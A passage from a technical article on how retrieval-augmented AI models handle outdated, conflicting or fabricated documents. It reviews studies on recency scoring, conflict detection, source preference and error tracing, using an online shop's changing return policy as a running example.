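| Policy A | 0.86 | 800 days or more | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Policy B | 0.84 | 54 days | 0.07 | 0.61 |
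| Help page C | 0.80 | 8 days | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Help page C ranks first by a wide margin because of its recent date stamp, so the second customer again hears that the limit is 30 days. If the shop deletes C, policy B ranks first by a small margin, which is right for the second customer and wrong for the first. With a half-life of a year, B would rank just ahead of C, but A would fall further behind. No choice of α and h works for both customers, because the formula does not include the date of purchase.

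Developers also have to choose the half-life for each subject. *Chronofy* (2026) found that the best rate of decay ranged from zero for stable medical diagnoses to very fast for political events, and that favouring the newest text without tuning the rate did harm. Grofsky's settings did not transfer between collections either. On a large set of computer log-on records, the defaults never ranked the newest relevant record in the top ten, but a three-day half-life and a lower weight on similarity put it there for both test questions.

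Even a well-chosen formula can only reorder what the search has already found. Grofsky asked five questions about recent security flaws in a collection of 4,500 records. For four of them, the newest relevant record was not among the 50 most similar, so a system that reordered only those 50 could not have returned it. Scoring the whole collection put the newest record in the top ten for two questions at the default weight and for three when age counted more, though with more off-topic results. Five questions are too few for precise estimates, but the same limit applies to any system that uses age only after a similarity search.

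Scoring by age suits news, incident reports and other material that gradually becomes less useful, but an official rule applies in full until its last day and then stops applying to new cases. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that re-ordering by date helps when the dates are trustworthy, but that recency alone cannot show whether a text still applies. *TimelyRAG* (2026) instead compares the date in the question with the period in which each text was in effect, since a document's effective dates often differ from the date it was added to the store.

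The kind of date also matters for hard filters. Grofsky's filter for questions about the past keeps every document dated on or before the day in question. For the shop's first customer, who bought on 20 February, it would keep both A and B, because the shop published B on 15 February. A filter on validity periods would keep A and drop B, but it would also need a rule for help page C, which has no validity period. Excluding all such pages would remove C but may also remove much of the document store, while including them would keep C.

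### Resolving the conflict when the new text arrives

With version labels or age scores, contradictions stay in the store, and the system deals with them when someone asks a question. A system can instead check for contradictions when it adds a document.

*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called ERASE. It stores short factual statements, each with a record of when the system knew it to be true or false. When a new document arrives, ERASE finds the stored statements most similar to it, and a language model judges whether the document supports, contradicts or doesn't affect each one. If the document contradicts a statement, ERASE marks the statement false from that time or rewrites it as something true. It then adds the new facts. For instance, after an article on the death of Elizabeth II, it would rewrite the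 statement that she is Scotland's head of state to name Charles III.

The researchers tested ERASE on questions about a stream of news articles and about simulated conversations in which people's circumstances changed. It beat ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 points with one language model and 6 to 10 with another. It was no better than the alternatives when a change had consequences that the text did not mention, such as when a person changes jobs and so gains new colleagues. The search often missed some of the statements that needed editing. Both language models were small and date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones might do better.

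ERASE is less suitable for authoritative documents. It dates a change from when the new document appeared, so it could mark the shop's 30-day rule as false on 15 February, two weeks before the rule stopped covering new purchases. Even after that, the rule still applied to earlier purchases. An assistant also could not quote a statement rewritten by ERASE as the shop's policy, because the shop never published that wording.

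Zahweh and colleagues let users resolve conflicts between documents. When someone uploads a document, their system compares each new chunk with similar chunks from other files and uses a language model to check whether any pair conflicts. If it finds a conflict, it holds the new chunk back and shows both texts to the user, who can keep the old one, keep the new one, keep both with a label that records the disagreement, or write a replacement.

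To test this, the researchers made 100 documents and a revised version of each, with some passages changed to give a different answer to a question. An altered passage reached the model for 85% of the affected questions without the check and 18% with it. When the system flagged a conflict between chunks, it was right 95% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the real conflicts. The misses were typically pairs of chunks that were identical except for one name or number, a difference the model detected but classed as unimportant. Two versions that differ only in giving 30 or 60 days, or a tax rate of 26.5% or 25%, would be such a pair.

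The effect on answers was smaller. Accuracy on the affected questions rose from 61.0% to 63.5% with one way of ranking chunks and from 51.0% to 56.5% with another, and neither gain was statistically significant. The test differed from real revisions because a simulated reviewer resolved every detected conflict correctly, which a busy employee would not do. The correct choice was also always the original version, so the test was more like protecting a store from corrupted copies than updating it with a new policy.

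A human check at upload is still useful for questions that software can't settle. The person uploading policy B may know that A still covers earlier purchases, or can ask a colleague who does. But none of the four options records this properly, because keeping only B loses A and keeping both leaves the model to choose between them. A better form would ask when the new text takes effect and which cases it covers, and store the answers with both documents.

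### What deleting old versions costs

Many organisations avoid the problem by keeping only the latest version in the store. *NuggetIndex* (2026) uses this approach as one of its baselines, called *LatestSnapshot*. The approach is simple and works when every question is about the present.

Keeping only the current version also makes some questions unanswerable. A French company asking about its 2019 corporate tax needs the 31% rate, which is missing from a store that holds only the current Article 219. The assistant may then apply 25%, and nothing in the retrieved text will show the error. The shop has the same problem with the customer who bought on 20 February.

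In court, the current version of a document can be misleading. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a negligence case against a doctor. The court has to judge the doctor by the medical knowledge at the time of treatment, so a system that used only the newest sources would apply a standard the doctor could not have known.

Editing the store can also gradually erase the past. ERASE's accuracy on questions about the earliest facts in its news collection fell from 85.9% at the start to 64.8% after all the later articles had arrived. Ordinary retrieval, which deletes nothing, fell further, from 85.1% to 58.2%. Keeping every text therefore doesn't protect older facts if the search can't tell old from new.

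Removing some versions does less damage than removing all but one. Stuhlmann and colleagues deleted intermediate releases until only 26% remained, then asked when particular features were added. VersionRAG identified the exact release for only 20% of the questions, because most of the right releases had been deleted. For 85%, it still correctly identified the two remaining versions between which the change happened. So a company that cannot recover every past policy can still benefit from the ones it has, if the assistant gives a range instead of an exact date.

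Instead of deleting old versions, a system can keep them with their validity periods and leave them out of ordinary searches. Xu's design archives superseded passages so that staff can later trace why an answer changed. For the shop, the search would use only policy B unless the customer gives a purchase date before 1 March, when it would switch to policy A. The switch depends on the assistant recognizing that the date matters.

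## When an old document overrides what the model knows

A search sometimes returns only a superseded text. The document store may lack the current version, or the current version may rank too low to reach the model. The assistant can then compare the old text only with what it learned in training.

When an official document contradicts what a model remembers, either one may be out of date, so the model can't always trust the document or always trust its memory. A model trained in 2025 has probably learned that France's standard rate of corporate income tax is 25%. If someone asks for this year's rate and the search returns the 2020 text of Article 219, which gives 28%, the model should keep to what it learned. By contrast, the online fee for incorporating a company in the UK has been £100 since 1 February 2026, so a model trained before then probably remembers a lower figure and should accept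 the one on the government's page.

The document's date settles only some of these cases. A page published after the model's training cutoff may describe a change the model never learned about. If the page is older than the cutoff, the model may know of a later text that replaced it, but many old pages are still in force.

Research on conflicts between a document and a model's own knowledge is about five years old. *Memory vs. Context?* recounts that Longpre and colleagues set out a framework for studying these conflicts in 2021, and that Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's choice depends strongly on whether the contradicting text is coherent. Much of the early work used passages that researchers had made false, for example by swapping one name for another. An outdated official document differs because it was correct when it was published.

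### A current document and an outdated memory

*Stale-Document Poisoning*, a paper of September 2026, tests both directions on real changes. Three researchers at the University of Southern Denmark collected 317 reversals, cases in which an official source replaced or withdrew an earlier rule or recommendation. Of these, 87 concern medicine, 100 law, 60 software and 70 the policies of online platforms. Each has a question, the current answer, the formerly correct answer, and a dated official source for both. One change the paper mentions is that guidelines have withdrawn or narrowed the advice to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even when the heart still pumps well. Another is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had made courts defer to federal agencies.

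The researchers first tested memory alone by asking 12 models medical questions without giving them any documents. On 33 reversals that were years old, the models answered 88% to 100% correctly. On 87 recent ones, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5 7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 87%. The drop was statistically significant for 10 of the 12 models. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may also be harder for other reasons.

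Current documents corrected nearly all of these errors. The researchers gave six models a line stating the current recommendation for each of the 87 recent reversals and told them to follow it. Four models then answered all 87 questions correctly, and the other two each answered 86 correctly. Each model corrected 97% to 100% of the answers it had got wrong from memory, and none of the correct answers became wrong.

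Another study suggests that models rarely ignore a document and simply answer from memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, replaced the names, dates and figures with invented ones, and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. The models did worse on the altered articles, by up to 16 percentage points on some kinds of question, but their wrong answers were rarely the real-world facts. A model may therefore find an amended rule with unfamiliar figures slightly harder to apply, but it is unlikely to fall back on the old figures.

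### An old document and a correct memory

Models follow old documents readily too. To measure how often, the researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without a document. They then added a line giving the old recommendation and its year, and asked again. They call the harm "stale-document poisoning", although nobody has tampered with the text, and measure it by the share of correct answers overturned:

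P = (questions in E that the model no longer answers correctly) ÷ (all questions in E)

E is the set of questions the model answered correctly from memory, so the formula excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway. It counts an unclear answer as overturned.

In the mildest version of the test, the prompt presented the old recommendation as dated "retrieved documentation" and gave no instruction about it. On medical questions, this overturned 16 of 53 correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B (30%) and 19 of 51 from Qwen2.5 7B (37%). When the researchers added the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Each model lost 19 more answers and recovered none. An operator might well write a similar instruction to stop an assistant from improvising, but it would push the model to give up a correct answer whenever the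 document store returned an old text.

The heading mattered less. When the prompt called the old text the "most current" documentation and gave no instruction, Qwen's rate rose from 37% to 61%, but Llama's barely changed. With the instruction, the heading made no detectable difference to either model.

For the comparison across subjects, the researchers used both the "most current" heading and the instruction. They tested four models that anyone can download.

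| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were no safer overall. In medicine they lost a larger share of their correct answers than the small ones did.

These are the figures to compare with the 97% to 100% for current documents, because both tests told the models to follow the text. A model that copied any document it was given would score 100% on both. The larger models came close to this in medicine but mostly kept their correct answers in software.

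Old documents also misled GPT-5.5, the most capable model in the study, even though it answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly from memory, depending on the subject. After seeing one old recommendation, it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). It also changed 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though those samples are too small for precise rates.

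Recognising that a text may be out of date was not enough either. In a separate test, the researchers showed each medical recommendation to the two small models, with the year of its source and the date of the question, and asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 old recommendations superseded, but it also applied that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen called 76 of the old ones uncertain. When the researchers compared these labels with the models' answers to the medical questions, they found that recognising old text had made little difference. Llama had labelled the old text superseded for all 53 questions that it could answer from memory, yet when given that text, it no longer answered 35 of them correctly.

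### Dates and the end of validity

An old document and a current one differ in content as well as age, so comparing them can't show whether a model responds to age at all. The researchers therefore picked 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old rule stopped applying. They showed the model the same old text, question, answer options and instructions twice, changing only the date as of which it had to answer. On the earlier date the old rule was still valid, and on the later one it was not. The measure is the applicability gap:

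G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

R is the share of questions to which the model gives the old answer on dates when the old text was valid, minus that share on dates when it was not. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model whose answers don't depend on the date scores 0.

Each model took the test in three forms. One form gave only the dates. The other two also stated when the old rule stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

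| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched fully from the old answer to the new one on only 6 and 7 of the 50 questions. When the prompt also stated the end of validity, in either a sentence or a table, Qwen2.5 72B switched on all 50. Llama 3.1 70B switched on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The small models improved much less.

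The low scores in the first column do not prove that the models ignored the dates. The prompt gave the dates of the text and the question, but the models had to remember when the rule changed, which they may never have learned. A score near 0 could also mean either that a model followed the old text on both dates or that it gave the current answer on both. The test shows more clearly that the large models can compare a date with a stated deadline.

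The online shop's policy A also lacks an end date. The shop should add one to the page for its customers anyway, and that would be enough for a large model to tell whether the policy still applies.

### Inside the model

The researchers also examined how the date affects the answer inside the two large models. A model converts the words of a prompt into lists of numbers and revises these in a series of layers before it answers. For each model, the researchers took up to 20 questions on which the answer switched as it should. They ran the prompt with the later date but replaced the numbers at that date's position with those from the earlier-date prompt, and the model's preference returned to the old answer. The same replacement at the position of the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect.

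Replacing those numbers at the first layer is nearly the same as editing the date in the prompt, so this first result is unsurprising. Tracing the effect through later layers was more informative. In Llama 3.1 70B, the change of date had 75% of its full effect on the answer by layer 39, and in Qwen2.5 72B it had 80% by layer 63. Attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's, handled the early part of this processing. Many of the same heads also helped when the model compared two ordinary dates or checked whether a number passed a threshold.

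The models therefore seem to use a general ability to compare quantities to judge whether a rule has expired, which works only if they have both quantities. That fits the jump between the first column of the table and the others. The findings cover only questions on which the models already behaved correctly, so they do not explain the failures.

Pushing the internal state of Qwen2.5 7B toward the current answer corrected at most 2 of 14 overturned medical answers, no better than pushing it in random directions.

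### Ranking newer texts higher

The researchers also tried to keep old texts from reaching the model. Their re-ranker takes the four passages most similar to the question and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Recency is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest document in the store to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about one text replacing another, and 0 otherwise. The store held one current and two outdated documents for each reversal.

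With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. In law, the rate fell from 64% to 54% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 70% to 61% for GPT-4o. In medicine, it fell from 61% to 56% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 62% to 53% for GPT-4o. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant, but more than half of the answers still went wrong. Without dates, the changes ranged from a 4-point improvement to a 1-point loss, and none was significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document, which was worse than ranking by similarity alone.

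In a simpler experiment, a rule that always preferred the newer text, given correct dates, cut the overturned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. The researchers treat this only as a proof of principle, because real document stores rarely have such clean dates.

With the similarities assumed earlier, the formula would rank the shop's policy B first, because B has the same year as help page C and matches the question slightly better. That ranking is right for the second customer, who bought on 2 March, but the first customer needs policy A, which gets no credit for recency because it is the oldest text.

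### How far the results apply

Most of the poisoning results come from open models released in 2024. GPT-5.5 is the only recent commercial model in the comparison across subjects, and the 50-question test of dates included no commercial models. Choosing between that test's two answer options is also easier than answering a customer's question in free text.

The documents were very short, usually a year and a one-line recommendation. A full guideline might contain clues that it is out of date, such as a reference to a trial that later ones have superseded, but it might also be more convincing. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models with short claims that contradicted or confirmed what they knew. The models relied less on their own knowledge when the claims referred to the details of the question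 than when the claims were bare.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* used GPT-4o to classify free-text answers. On a sample of 200, GPT-4o matched the final human labels 92.5% of the time, but only 84% of the time for answers about platform policy. In nine of its 15 errors, it marked an answer as current when the human reviewers did not. The task was also hard for people, and the two human labellers initially agreed on only 76% of the sample.

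*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem persists in newer models. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and wrote realistic documents supporting a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 relied on their own knowledge more often than the others. About a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the correct answer.

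The models were less likely to follow absurd claims than plausible ones. In a second test with realistic tasks, they flagged the conflict in nearly all cases when the document was implausible, but in only about a quarter when it was highly plausible. Luo and colleagues' documents were false from the start, so the result does not carry over directly. But an outdated official text is likely to be highly plausible, because experts wrote it, it uses the right vocabulary, and it was correct for years.

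The newest models may be less easily misled by dates. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and swapped their supposed collection dates, which should not affect the answer. The swap lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 points, but lowered the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by about 2 points at most. Ignoring an irrelevant date is a different task from working out when a rule expired, though, and the 50-question test has not yet been run on models of that generation.

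### When the model remembers both versions

The discussion so far has treated the model's memory as either current or outdated, but it often holds both versions. In *When Facts Change: Probing LLMs on Evolving Knowledge with evolveQA*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) measured which version models give when no document is present.

The researchers built their questions from three series of dated official announcements: Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud service announcements and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. One question asks how many of Amazon's regions offer its search service Kendra. Successive announcements gave the number as four, five and seven. The largest set has 922 questions. The researchers matched the correct answers to each model's training cutoff, so no model had to know about a change that came after its training.

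The 12 models answered 12% to 51% of the open-ended questions correctly, depending on the model and the series. Between 23% and 55% of their answers had once been right but were out of date. Almost every model did better on comparable questions about facts that had not changed. On Amazon's announcements, GPT-5-mini scored 55% on the questions about unchanged facts and 30% on those about changed facts.

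The models had often stored the current answer even when they gave an outdated one. When the researchers asked the same questions again as multiple choice, the models picked the current answer an average of 32% of the time for the outbreak reports, 41% for Microsoft's announcements and 45% for Amazon's. Guessing accounts for some of those correct choices. Listing old answers among the options also made the questions harder, lowering GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on Amazon's announcements from 63% to 48%.

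Telling the models the current date generally did not help, which matches the weak effect of dates in the 50-question test. Specifying the product and feature in question more precisely raised accuracy by up to 11 points. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5-mini, one of the newest, gave the most correct open-ended answers in all three series.

An assistant can't always catch an outdated page by checking it against what it learned in training, because it may remember the same outdated answer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a small study of agents' stored notes, found that an obsolete fact can override a correction even when the model is given both. The obsolete facts often matched common knowledge, so familiarity may have been part of the reason, but the study did not isolate its effect.

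### What it costs to make models more sceptical

If models follow documents too readily, developers could train or instruct them to resist. The difficulty is that resistance also blocks useful corrections.

Li and colleagues found that when a model's own answer was right and an outside claim was wrong, the models kept their answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and on whether the claim came from a user or a document. When the claim was right and the model was wrong, they accepted it 78% to 90% of the time. Most models preferred claims from documents to claims from users, and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant strengthened that preference. The questions covered common sense and school mathematics, so they did not test facts that go out of date.

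The researchers then trained two small models on a mixture of correct, incorrect and conflicting claims. After training, Qwen3 8B kept 67% of its correct answers when given wrong claims, up from 18%, but it accepted 65% of valid corrections, down from 92%. For an assistant whose knowledge is a year old, the harm from rejecting more valid corrections could outweigh the benefit of resisting more wrong claims.

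A prompt can have a similar drawback. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash common misconceptions as its retrieved text, and it answered only 15% of 500 questions correctly. They then had the model write down the answer the document implied and the answer it would give from memory, compare them, look for the claim behind any conflict, and decide how to answer. Accuracy rose to 62%.

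On a larger set of documents with milder errors, the five steps raised accuracy from 63% to 78%. A plain instruction to use the document but override it when it contradicted established facts reached 73.5%, which was most of the gain. The gain was smaller when the researchers had shifted dates or times in the document, the errors that most resemble outdated text. Accuracy on those rose from 68.8% to 71.3%, a difference that chance could explain.

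The five steps lowered accuracy from 85% to 67% when the documents contained no errors. By these figures, the steps improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the retrieved documents are wrong, and an operator whose document store is that unreliable should fix it first.

Stating when the old text stopped applying did not have this drawback in the 50-question test. Qwen2.5 72B gave the old answer to every question for which the old text still applied and to none of the others. But someone has to find the end date and put it next to the passage.

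## How models choose between retrieved documents that disagree

When a model receives both the current version of a document and an older one, it can choose between them by date, source, how often a claim appears, position in the prompt, or what each version says about the cases it covers. Models respond to all of these cues, but only the last shows directly whether a rule applies to the user's case.

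### One outdated passage next to the current one

To build the benchmark *HoH*, researchers compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, found facts that had changed, and had a language model write a question about each. For example, for a question about which team the basketball player Russell Westbrook plays for, the current answer in the data is the Denver Nuggets and the outdated one is the Los Angeles Clippers.

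The researchers gave three models from 2024 a passage with the current answer and a second passage that either gave the outdated answer or covered a similar topic without answering the question. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prioritise the newest information.

| Model | Correct with an irrelevant passage | Correct with an outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
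| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.8% | 55.6% |

The models could have found the right answer by following the prompt's instruction to compare two dates. Irrelevant text alone did little harm. With six irrelevant passages, Llama 3.1 70B still answered 93% of the questions correctly.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy, and the better order differed between models. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% correctly when the current passage came first and 75% when the outdated one did. Qwen2.5 7B answered 42% correctly with the current passage first and 70% with the outdated one first. A developer who sorts passages by date therefore has to test which order works better for each model they use.

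The researchers also asked the models whether each passage was current. Llama 3.1 70B answered 76% of the questions correctly when it judged both passages current, but 52% when it judged neither current. Recognising the current passage seems to help more than recognising the outdated one.

### Invented publication dates

Dates can also affect how a model ranks passages by relevance. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven language models each rank 100 undated passages from search results for each of 129 queries. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of every passage and had the model rank the list again. The lowest-ranked passage got 1 January 2025, the one above it 1 January 2024, and so on up to the highest-ranked passage, which got 1926.

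The new dates moved passages by an average of 1.8 to 5.3 places, depending on the model and the collection of passages. The largest shift in the study was 95 places, in a ranking by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average.

These figures probably overstate how much the models favour new text. The passages ranked highest at the start had the oldest dates, so any reordering, even a random one, would have made the top ten newer. The researchers did not test a neutral label for comparison. In another test, four open models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. When the researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, the models changed their choice in 9% to 25% of pairs on average. This test also lacked a neutral label, so some of those changes may have come from the extra words rather than the dates.

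Larger models were generally steadier than smaller ones from the same developer, but dates affected all seven. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

In the earlier 50-question test, by contrast, dates alone barely changed the answers. The model had only one text and had to know when its rule ended. When a model has several texts, it can simply rank them by date. Dates can therefore fail to make a model drop an expired rule but still make it rank a recently edited page higher.

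### Government, newspaper or individual

Models also take the publisher into account. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place, product or organisation, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects did not exist, the models could not check the tables against their training memory. The researchers measured how likely each model was to give the answer in table 1, first without any sources and then with a source named for each table:

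source preference = P(answer in table 1, with sources) − P(answer in table 1, without sources)

A positive result means naming the sources moved the model toward table 1. The researchers averaged the result over 7,440 pairs of tables. They showed each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever text comes first or last.

Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred a table with a source to one without, and a newspaper with a large circulation to one with a small circulation.

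This ranking is useful when a tax authority's page contradicts a forum post, but it can do harm when the official text is the outdated one. It would favor the abandoned GOV.UK page with the old £13 fee over a newspaper report of the increase to £100.

A model's stated trust in a source does not reliably predict its behaviour. The researchers asked models which sources they trusted and compared their answers with their choices between conflicting tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the reverse of its behaviour.

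### Repeated claims

Repeating a table could reverse the models' ranking of sources, but naming two users above a single copy did not. When the researchers set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from social media users, all 13 models switched to the social media version, and the average preference moved by 34 points. It moved by 30 points when both copies came from the same user, although the second copy added no new evidence. When the researchers instead named two users above one table, the models stayed with the government's version and the preference moved by only 6 points.

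Old policies have had more time to spread than new ones. Over the years, staff copy a company's policy into FAQs, leaflets and regional websites, whereas a new policy may start out on a single page. Software can remove identical copies before they reach the model, but reworded copies are harder to catch.

Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to respond the same way whether or not a table was repeated, and added a prompt about credibility. When an unsourced table appeared twice against a government table, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table.

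The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so an assistant that works through the texts might do better. But few of them declined to answer when they could. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, although nothing in the prompt favoured either table.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

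Tests with invented tables show which cues can influence a model, but not how often conflicting texts cause errors in real searches. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* using TREK, a method for tracing errors together with two sets of test questions.

The tracing software starts from a wrong answer. It has the question, the correct answer, the pages that support it, and a record of the model's searches. It then checks two things:

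1. **Whether the search found the evidence.** The software looks for the supporting pages among the search results. If they are missing, a language model looks for the same facts in the pages that the search did return. If the facts are missing too, the language model reviews the search queries. Queries about the wrong person, date or fact count as a query error. If the queries were reasonable, the software records a retrieval error.
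2. **Whether the model could use the evidence.** The software reruns the same model on the supporting pages alone. If the answer is still wrong, it records an interpretation error, such as misreading a table. If the answer is now right, it reruns the model on the supporting pages together with the original search results. If the answer becomes wrong again, it records a distraction error.

A single wrong answer can contain an error of each kind. The software's labels closely matched those of two human reviewers (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

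Suppose the online shop's assistant tells the second customer, who has 60 days under policy B, that the limit is 30 days. If the search missed B, the error began in the search. If the model answers correctly when given only B but says 30 days when policy A and help page C are added, those two texts led to the wrong answer.

The researchers collected 144 real questions whose answers typically change over days or weeks, in subjects such as sport, finance and politics. The models answered them with and without a search tool.

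| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |

The researchers then traced the errors of the two best models, excluding cases where the answer key or the grader was wrong. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures involved an error after retrieval, and 27.8% involved the query or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Most errors after retrieval were distraction errors, though interpretation errors became more common on harder questions.

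The shares are rough because, judging by the percentages and significance tests, they are based on only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The count also includes some cases where the search never found the right page, because the software supplies missing pages before the rerun. In those cases, the model would probably have failed even with a better search.

Differences in setting may explain why this seems to conflict with the evidence that retrieval systems often miss the right version. GPT-5.4 can search the whole web repeatedly and change its queries, while a shop's assistant may search once, in a document store where two versions of a policy look almost the same. Search quality also mattered in TREK. With outside search tools, GPT-5.4 answered 41.0% of questions correctly using Tavily and 36.1% using DuckDuckGo, both lower than its score with no search.

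### Distractors that are not merely old

To find out what distracts models, Hu and colleagues built fixed sets of pages for the same 144 questions, using four kinds of distractor:

- **Outdated pages** are real pages that were correct at an earlier date.
- **Off-target pages** are real pages that answer a slightly different question, and they are often newer than the correct page. For a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards, one such page names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists.
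- **Republished pages** are outdated pages with a new date.
- **Fabricated pages** are copies of the correct page with a fact changed.

The republished and fabricated pages had invented web addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". In the last condition, the researchers hid all the addresses. Each prompt contained the correct pages and up to 20 distractors.

| Pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
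|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated and off-target pages added | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| All four kinds added, addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| All four kinds added, addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini lost 6.3 points when the only distractors were outdated pages, and 36.8 points when the distractors included all four kinds and addresses were hidden. A third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, lost 7.5 and 35.7 points in the same two conditions. The number of distractors does not explain the difference, because the prompts were similar in length and raising the number of outdated pages from 5 to 20 had no significant effect on GPT-5.4-mini.

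The researchers then swapped dates or addresses between pages without changing the text. Swapping dates between correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping addresses between correct and adversarial pages lowered it by 23.6 points. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on dates and sources rather than on content.

Part of that reliance is reasonable. The prompt told the models to use the documents' dates to order conflicting values, so a model that followed a false date was partly acting on its instructions. A reader would also distrust a page from "totally-real-news.info", even if its text were correct. The study by Oh and colleagues also suggested that the newest models may follow false dates less often.

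Fabricated pages are unlikely in a company's own document store, but the other three kinds are common there. Help page C is in effect a republished page, because it has an old rule and a fresh date. It is on the shop's own website, so a model can't tell from its address that the rule is old. Policy B is an off-target page for the customer who bought on 20 February, because it is newer and closely related but does not cover that purchase.

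### Three attempted remedies

Hu and colleagues tested three methods that might protect a model from distractors.

**Re-ranking** scores each page by relevance and age, then passes on the top ten. The score is:

relevance × 2^(−(age in days ÷ 365)²)

A page's age is measured back from the end of the year the question concerns. A page keeps half its score at one year old and one-sixteenth at two.

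With **filtering**, the model first lists the pages that meet every requirement in the question, are trustworthy, and contain the latest information valid for the relevant time. It then answers from those pages only.

**Structured comparison** has the model extract a candidate answer and the supporting passage from every page, then compare the candidates.

| Method, with GPT-5.4-mini | Outdated | Outdated and off-target | All four, addresses visible | All four, addresses hidden |
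|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.6% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| Re-ranking | 62.5% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Filtering | 62.5% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 43.1% |
| Structured comparison | 62.5% | 56.9% | 35.4% | 34.7% |

None of the methods reached the 70.8% that GPT-5.4-mini scored when given only the correct pages. Re-ranking failed, as scoring by age did in the shop example, because a republished page is relevant and has a recent date, so the formula gives it a high score.

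Filtering helped when there were adversarial pages, by 14.5 points with the addresses visible and 9.1 with them hidden. Qwen3.8 27B gained about as much. The models could evidently judge documents better than their direct answers suggested, but they used this ability much less when they weren't asked to judge each document. Filtering did not help when the distractors were merely outdated or off-target, so an operator whose store contains only genuine documents may gain little from the extra step.

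### When the dates are missing

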